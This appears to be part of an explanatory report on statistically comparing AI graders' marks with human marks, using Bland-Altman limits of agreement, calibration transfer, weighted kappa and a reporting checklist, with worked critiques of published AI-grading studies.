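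Dubois and colleagues also suggest setting a region of practical equivalence, a range of effects too small to matter. It works like a tolerance for the average difference: the graders count as equivalent if the whole interval for their difference lies inside it. Dubois and colleagues mention a conventional range of ±0.18 log-odds. An effect within that range would raise a 50% chance to 54% at most, but an evaluator comparing two closely matched systems might need a narrower range.

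The regression complements Bland-Altman analysis but does not replace it. It can estimate several biases at once and accounts for the ends of the scale, but its coefficients do not show how far apart two scores for one answer are likely to be. The basic version also has no term for the individual answer, so it does not account for both graders having scored the same work. All the published examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but do not show how biased real graders are.

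### Using a calibration somewhere new

A calibration rule describes how one AI grader's marks for one kind of work compare with one set of human marks. Corsi and colleagues found that only parts of it transferred between universities. Each model's mean difference varied by no more than a mark out of 100 across the three universities, perhaps because the prompts included each university's usual distribution of grades. The spread varied much more. With Claude's bias removed, its limits would be about ±13 marks at Nottingham and ±20 at Manchester Metropolitan, so a study at Nottingham alone would have badly understated the limits at Manchester Metropolitan. The models' weighted average needed stretching by a factor of 1.4 at Nottingham and 2.1 at Cambridge to match the spread of the human marks.

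The average error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. Corsi and colleagues attribute only 12% of that difference to the mix of strong and weak work, and the rest to larger errors on work in the same grade band. Adjusting for a new group's grade distribution would therefore have left most of the difference.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested transfer between tasks on a larger scale in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitting corrections on one type of task and applying them to another in 1,176 transfers. Language models estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and automatic checks, not people, determined whether it was. A two-parameter correction from the old task had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for a one-parameter correction fitted to 16 examples from the new task. Afrin and Shihab also proved that, without further assumptions, no method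 can guarantee good calibration on a new task using only unlabelled examples from it, so watching the AI's own scores for changes cannot replace new reference scores.

Preliminary results in *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) are consistent with this. Corrections carried over from another set of human ratings improved on the raw scores but did much worse than corrections fitted to the new set. The paper's own method had an error of 0.850 with transferred corrections and 0.473 with fitted ones.

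A calibration can also fail on a familiar task when the answers come from a new AI system. Landesberg and Narayan fitted their rule to one system's answers and tested it on four others. It held for three of them but scored the fourth, which was instructed to be unhelpful, 0.31 too high on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend checking the mean difference separately for every system. If a system fails this check, the evaluator should recalibrate or stop reporting its absolute score.

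What to recheck depends on what has changed:

| Change | Human scores needed | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| AI version or prompt | Existing scores, if nobody used them to tune the new version | Mean difference, slope and spread |
| Task, rubric or student group | New scores for the new work | Mean difference, slope and spread |
| AI system under test | New scores for that system's answers | Mean difference, compared with the other systems |
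| Human graders or marking standard | Scores from the new graders | Mean difference, slope and spread |

A new AI version is the easiest change to check because it can mark old scripts that humans have already scored. Comparing the bias towards two systems takes more work. If s is 1.8 marks, 100 human-scored answers from each system leave the difference in bias uncertain by half a mark either way, and halving that uncertainty takes about 400 answers from each.

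## Which errors are common, and what should a report contain?

Readers can find many errors in published comparisons with a calculator, because the numbers in a Bland-Altman analysis depend on one another. For example, the mean difference has to lie halfway between the limits of agreement. But papers often leave out information that readers need. Abu-Arafeh, Jordan and Drummond (2016), in *Reporting of method comparison studies*, scored 42 papers from five anaesthesia journals. More than half had not set a tolerance in advance. Of the 32 with several measurements per patient, no more than five gave confidence intervals for the limits.

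Four recent studies of AI grading have similar problems. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (Jade and Yartsev, 2025) used ChatGPT to mark 557 answers by 215 students on a postgraduate medical course. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and expert evaluation in endodontic education* (Alpay, Darafarin and colleagues, 2025) used X-rays of 32 root canal treatments by dental students. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 160 conference abstracts. The largest study, *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), tested four models on 1,200 answers from a university exam on Linux commands.

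| Work and AI grader | Scale | Mean difference | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation answers, ChatGPT | out of 10 | −1.34 | −5.21 to +2.52 |
| Root canals (overextension or perforation), ChatGPT-4o | 1 to 5 | +1.58 | −1.60 to +4.76 |
| Abstracts, ChatGPT-5 | 1 to 5 | +0.24 | −0.99 to +1.47 |
| Abstracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 to 5 | −0.02 | −1.13 to +1.08 |
| Linux answers, Gemini 3.0 Pro with rubric | out of 0.25 to 1.25 | −0.014 | not reported |

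### Mistaking a small mean difference for agreement

A small bias doesn't establish agreement, because the limits of agreement can still be wide, as they were for the breathing meters. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Bland-Altman plots confirmed "reasonable concordance" because all three models had acceptable or negligible bias. Claude's mean difference on the abstracts was only −0.02 and not statistically significant (p = 0.58). But if Claude gives an abstract 3.5, the limits of agreement place the reviewers' average between about 2.4 and 4.6, on a rubric where 2 is "low" and 5 is "excellent".

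Readers can also easily confuse the confidence interval for the mean difference with the limits of agreement. For Claude, the published limits are 2.21 points apart and imply a confidence interval of about −0.11 to +0.07, which is 0.18 points wide. If items are independent, the limits are about √n times as wide as the interval, because the limits extend 1.96s either side of the mean difference and the interval extends about 1.96s/√n. With 160 items, the ratio is about 12.6. A report should give both ranges and label each one.

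The Linux study has the opposite problem. Three instructors marked every answer, and the average difference between them was −0.008 points (95% confidence interval −0.010 to −0.005). Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues describe this as "no significant systematic bias". But the interval excludes zero, which means the difference is statistically significant, as MedCalc explains in its instructions for the plot. A better description would be "significant but very small".

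Even that would hide something, because −0.008 summarises three pairs of instructors. These are their final grades out of 10, where 5 is a pass:

| Instructor | Average grade | Students failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.33 | 43.7% |
| B | 5.36 | 44.8% |
| C | 5.54 | 39.1% |

A and B were almost identical, while C was more generous by about 0.2 grade points. The percentages are consistent with a class of 87, in which C would have failed 34 students and B 39. Averaging the pairs also makes the result depend on the order of subtraction. The average of A − B, A − C and B − C is −0.14 grade points, but the average of A − B, B − C and C − A is zero for any three graders. Reporting each pair separately avoids these problems, as does using a method designed for several graders, such as the one in *An Extension of the Bland–Altman Plot* (Möller, Debrabant and colleagues, 2021).

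The study explains limits of agreement but gives none for the instructors or the models. We can still calculate a minimum width for the limits for Gemini, whose mean absolute error was 0.10 points. The standard deviation of the differences is at least √(mean absolute error² − mean difference²), which is 0.099, so the limits must extend at least 0.19 points either side of the mean difference. That is three-quarters of the marks on a 0.25-point question.

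### Calling the limits acceptable

Liu and colleagues describe ChatGPT's limits of −0.99 to +1.47 as "reasonable", but they had not set a tolerance. The limits would just meet a tolerance of 1.5 points but not a tolerance of 1 point. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 86% of ChatGPT's scores were within 1 point of the reviewers' average and 54% were within half a point. Whether that is good enough depends on how the conference would use the scores.

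Researchers often make the mistake of setting a tolerance after the analysis. Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, compared seven reporting lists and demonstrated the best one on heart measurements, but acknowledged that nobody had set a tolerance for those measurements beforehand. Researchers without a preset tolerance should say so. They can also report the percentage of differences that fall within several possible tolerances, so that readers can apply their own.

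Another mistake is to treat the number of points inside the limits as evidence of agreement. The limits are calculated from the same differences, so about 95% will fall inside them if the distribution is roughly normal, and Chebyshev's inequality guarantees at least 74% whatever the distribution. Even an AI that gave marks at random would have most of its differences inside the limits, because the limits would be very wide. OpenAnesthesia's teaching page *Bland-Altman Plots* nonetheless says that points close to the mean difference and within the limits suggest good agreement. Liu and colleagues similarly note that most of Gemini's differences fell within its limits.

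Jade and Yartsev make the same mistake when they call the 4.49% of "extreme discrepancies" a small proportion, since the limits are set so that about 5% of differences fall outside them. Much more usefully, they took 1 mark out of 10 as the usual acceptable difference in a high-stakes exam and found that 63% of ChatGPT's marks differed from the human's by more than that. (The count they give, 342 of 557, is 61%.) They rightly concluded that the AI was unsuitable.

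### Limits that cannot be right

Jade and Yartsev report two different sets of limits of agreement. The limits in their table, −5.21 to +2.52, are centred on the mean difference of −1.34 and match the table's standard deviation of 1.97 marks. The text gives limits of −3.83 to +2.24 and a standard deviation of 1.55 marks. Those limits are centred on −0.80, so they cannot belong to a mean difference of −1.34.

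The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion. Adding 1.34 marks to every AI score would remove the bias, but if the differences are normally distributed, more than half of the AI scores would still differ from the human scores by over one mark, whichever standard deviation is used.

In the dental study, ChatGPT-4o and one specialist scored each X-ray from 1 to 5 on five criteria. For overextension or perforation (damage or filling material beyond the root), the upper limit of agreement was +4.76, although the largest possible difference on this scale is 4. The formula can produce such a limit without an arithmetical error because it assumes a symmetrical bell shape and ignores where the scale ends. But a limit outside the possible range shows that the formula describes these differences badly. Alpay and colleagues say the AI gave "slightly higher scores" on most criteria, but on this one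 its scores averaged 1.58 points higher, or 40% of the scale's 4-point range.

To check whether the AI's scores are related to the individual X-rays, a researcher can shuffle them, pair them with the human scores at random, and recalculate the standard deviation of the differences, repeating this many times. Gerke did this 1,000 times with the heart measurements. The real standard deviation was 1.21, and the smallest from shuffled pairs was 7.12, so the agreement didn't come from everyone having similar heart measurements.

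The root canal scores would probably do badly on this test. If the two graders' scores are equally spread, the standard deviation of the real differences is √(1 − r) times that of the shuffled ones. The published correlation for procedural errors is 0.24, which would make the real limits only 13% narrower than the shuffled limits. In a second table, the average correlation from repeated resampling is −0.04, which would make them no narrower. The two correlations should be close, so at least one is probably wrong.

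### Scores with a top, a bottom and few steps

On a bounded scale, the largest possible difference between two scores depends on their average. If the scale runs from L to U and a script's two scores average A, they can differ by at most the smaller of 2(A − L) and 2(U − A). On a 1-to-5 scale, two scores that average 4.5 can differ by at most 1 point. The range of possible differences on the plot therefore narrows towards both ends of the scale.

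Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's differences shrank as the average score rose, especially above 4.5, and they recognise that this is partly because the scale ends. A difference of +1.47, ChatGPT's upper limit, is impossible for any abstract whose two scores average more than 4.27. Constant limits are too wide for such abstracts and may be too narrow for those in the middle of the scale.

The Linux answers are a more extreme example. The instructors gave full marks to about 557 of the 1,200 answers and zero to about 350, so roughly three-quarters were at one end of the scale or the other. Many of these are easy to mark, and agreement on them can hide larger errors on partly correct answers.

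The simplest remedy is to report how much of the work scores at each end of the scale and to calculate the limits separately for low, middle and high AI scores. Another is to let the limits vary with the score, using the two regressions described earlier. The Stata program *blandaltman* (Chatfield, Cole and colleagues, 2024) draws these varying limits by default, so users can see whether flat ones would be suitable. If only a student's total matters, the researcher should analyse totals, which are less likely to fall at the ends of the scale.

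Calibration can also produce marks outside the scale. A linear rule might turn 20 out of 20 into 20.6. The school would have to lower this to 20, so the researcher should do the same before calculating the limits of agreement.

Whole-number scores create diagonal bands. Suppose a human gives three answers 3 marks each, and the AI, averaged over several runs, gives them 2.5, 3.0 and 3.5. The differences are −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and the averages are 2.75, 3.00 and 3.25. The three dots lie on a line with a slope of 2. Every other human mark produces a parallel line, and these lines are not evidence of proportional bias.

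If both graders use whole numbers, many dots land in the same place on the plot. Two graders using a 1-to-5 scale can produce only 25 combinations of scores, so some of the dots for the 32 X-rays must overlap. Drawing larger dots for more common combinations solves this.

Rounding calibrated scores to whole marks adds about 1/12 to the variance of the differences. This barely changes the limits of agreement when the standard deviation of the differences is 1.8 marks, but widens them by about 15% when it is 0.5. A report should calculate the limits from the marks students would receive, after any rounding.

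### Several answers from one student

An AI that misreads one student's handwriting or style may make similar errors on all of that student's answers. In *Agreement between methods of measurement with multiple observations per individual*, Bland and Altman (2007) warn that treating several measurements of one person as independent can make the limits too narrow. They mention a study that compared two ways of measuring the heart's output using 2,390 observations from seven patients. Treating repeated AI runs as independent can also make the limits too narrow.

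Their method for paired measurements of a changing quantity also suits a set of different answers from each student:

1. Calculate the difference for each answer.
2. Use a one-way analysis of variance to obtain the mean square within students (W) and the mean square between students (B).
3. Estimate the between-student variance as (B − W) ÷ m, where m is the number of answers per student.
4. Add W to this variance and take the square root. The result replaces s in the formula for the limits.

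If students have different numbers of answers, m becomes:

m = [N² − (sum of the squared numbers of answers)] ÷ [(k − 1) × N]

N is the total number of answers and k is the number of students. Bland and Altman point out that they mistakenly told readers in their 1999 paper to multiply by this number instead of dividing by it.

Bland and Altman applied their method for repeated measurements to 60 pairs of heart measurements from 12 patients. The within-patient variance of the differences was 0.171 and the between-patient variance was 0.811, so the standard deviation of the differences was √0.982 = 0.991. Treating the 60 pairs as if they came from 60 different patients gave 0.961, and averaging each patient's measurements first gave 0.955. Both are slightly too small for a single pair of measurements.

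Correlation between the differences for one student's answers often affects the confidence intervals more than the limits. The Linux exam had about 14 answers per student. By the earlier calculation for errors on the same question, a correlation of 0.1 would make the correct interval around the mean difference about 50% wider. For calibration, all of a student's answers should go into the same set, so that the test work is fully separate from the work used to fit the rule.

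A different kind of dependence can force the mean difference to zero. Bland and Altman describe a study that measured each kidney's share of a patient's kidney function by two methods and plotted both kidneys. The shares add up to 100%, so if the methods differ by +5 percentage points for one kidney, they differ by −5 for the other. The same would happen if graders divided 10 points between two AI systems' answers and the researcher analysed the scores for both answers. Analysing only one kidney per patient, or one answer per pair, avoids this problem.

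### Pooled tasks

Opposite biases on different tasks can also cancel out, as they did in the three-course study by Kim and colleagues. In a milder example from the Linux exam, Gemini with the rubric marked slightly low on the easier questions and slightly high on the harder ones, and its overall mean difference was close to zero. It gave 63.0% of the available marks on basic file commands, compared with the instructors' 64.2%, and 50.6% on the most advanced commands, compared with their 49.2%.

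These gaps are small, but readers know this only because the study broke the results down. Researchers should report the mean difference for each task, with a confidence interval, and give separate limits where there is enough graded work. The dental study did this for its five criteria, where the AI's bias ranged from +0.21 to +1.58, so an average of +0.79 would not have described any of them well.

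### When a table or weighted kappa is better

Limits of agreement work poorly when there are only a few possible scores. Here is an invented example in which a human and an AI each score 100 answers from 0 to 3:

| | AI: 0 | AI: 1 | AI: 2 | AI: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 0 | 14 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Human: 1 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 2 | 30 |
| Human: 2 | 0 | 4 | 19 | 7 | 30 |
| Human: 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 20 |
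| Total | 17 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 100 |

The mean difference is +0.14 and the limits are −1.2 to +1.5. No answer can have a difference of 1.5, so these limits only show that the graders usually differ by 1 at most. The table is more informative because it shows that the two scores are identical for 64 answers and within one point for 96. The AI's score was higher on 24 answers and lower on 12.

The within-one figure makes agreement look better than it is, because two scores on a short scale are often within a point of each other by chance. If the AI's scores had been shuffled at random, 68% would have been within one point of the human's. A report should give this chance figure next to the observed one.

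Weighted kappa makes that comparison with chance in a single number. With quadratic weights, the formula is:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference ÷ mean squared difference expected by chance)

The observed mean squared difference is (32 × 1² + 4 × 2²) ÷ 100 = 0.48, because 32 answers differ by one point and 4 by two. Pairing every human score with every AI score gives the mean squared difference expected by chance, which is 2.12. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.48/2.12 = 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

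Ordinary kappa is a poor choice for numerical marks because it treats small and large disagreements alike. For the same table it is only 0.51. Jade and Yartsev report a kappa of −0.08, but their rubrics included quarter marks and they averaged the AI's marks over five sessions. Unless they grouped the marks first, a human 7.5 and an AI 7.25 would have counted as a complete disagreement.

For a scale with up to about six scores, a table with the percentages of exact and within-one agreement is usually clearest, and weighted kappa is a useful summary. On a 20-mark or 100-mark scale, the table becomes unwieldy and limits of agreement are better. Weighted kappa should not replace the table or the limits, because it does not show which grader is more generous and, like the intraclass correlation, it rises when the work is more varied.

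### What a report should contain

Abu-Arafeh and colleagues collected 29 recommendations from published advice and reduced them to a list of 13. Gerke found this the most comprehensive of the seven lists. It covers the tolerance, the structure of the data, repeatability, the plot and its assumptions, the mean difference and limits of agreement with their precision, and the software. It omits the reason for the sample size, which only one of the seven lists included.

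A medical list omits details specific to AI graders. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how AI companies report tests of whether their models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It asks evaluators to name the model used as an autograder, describe its instructions, and state whether they checked it against human experts or another autograder. It also asks them to say whether they chose the score that would cause concern before or after running the test.

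To measure agreement, the standard suggests Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or a Spearman correlation. Its model answer reports a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with three experts on 192 responses. An autograder could achieve that while scoring every response 5 percentage points too low. If the threshold for concern were 60%, an AI system that experts would score at 62% would get 57% from the autograder and appear safely below the threshold. Evaluators should therefore also report the mean difference, and the limits of agreement if individual scores matter.

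The following list combines the two sources and adds what calibration requires:

1. **Purpose:** what the scores are for, the tolerance, the reason for it, and when the researchers set it.
2. **Work:** the number of students, tasks and pieces of work, how the researchers chose them and decided how many to use, and any they excluded.
3. **Scale:** the lowest and highest scores, the size of the steps, and the share of scores at each end.
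4. **Human graders:** their number and qualifications, whether they worked independently and without seeing the AI's scores, and whether the reference is one person's score or an average.
5. **AI grader:** the exact model version, settings, prompt and rubric, and the number of runs per piece of work. Jade and Yartsev name both ChatGPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which are different models.
6. **Calibration:** the rule with its fitted numbers, the sizes of the calibration and test sets, how the researchers divided the work, and any rounding or cutting off.
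7. **Results before and after calibration, on the test set:** the direction of subtraction, the mean difference, the standard deviation, the limits, confidence intervals for the mean difference and both limits, and the percentage of differences within the tolerance. A mean difference of zero on the calibration set is automatic and should not count as a result.
8. **Plots:** raw scores against the average of the two graders, and calibrated scores against the calibrated AI score, which avoids the misleading slope.
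9. **Breakdown:** the mean difference for each task, group of students or AI system.
10. **Human-human baseline:** the same statistics for two human graders on the same work, and how closely each grader agrees with itself if anyone repeated the marking.
11. **Analysis:** how the researchers handled several answers from one student, what they assumed about the distribution, and the software they used.

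Here is a model paragraph with invented numbers. The result falls just short of the tolerance test, which is when clear wording matters most.

> Before marking began, we set a tolerance of 4 marks out of 20 for feedback on practice essays. Two teachers independently marked 300 essays, one per student, without seeing the AI's marks. We used teacher 1's mark as the human reference. We randomly assigned 150 essays to the calibration set and 150 to the test set. Model X (version of 3 March, one run per essay) used the teachers' rubric. From the calibration set, we derived the rule calibrated mark = 2.6 + 0.70 × AI mark, and we kept calibrated marks to one decimal place. On the test set, the mean difference (AI minus teacher 1) was +1.6 marks before calibration, with limits of agreement from −2.7 to +5.9. After calibration, it was +0.1 (95% confidence interval −0.2 to +0.4), with limits from −3.6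 (−4.2 to −3.1) to +3.8 (+3.3 to +4.4). The standard deviation of the differences fell from 2.2 to 1.9, and the correlation was 0.80 both times. The calibrated mark was within 4 marks of teacher 1's for 145 of the 150 essays. On the same essays, the limits for teacher 2 minus teacher 1 were −3.5 to +3.1. The AI's estimated limits after calibration were within our tolerance, but their confidence intervals extended beyond it, so we cannot yet conclude that the AI meets the tolerance.
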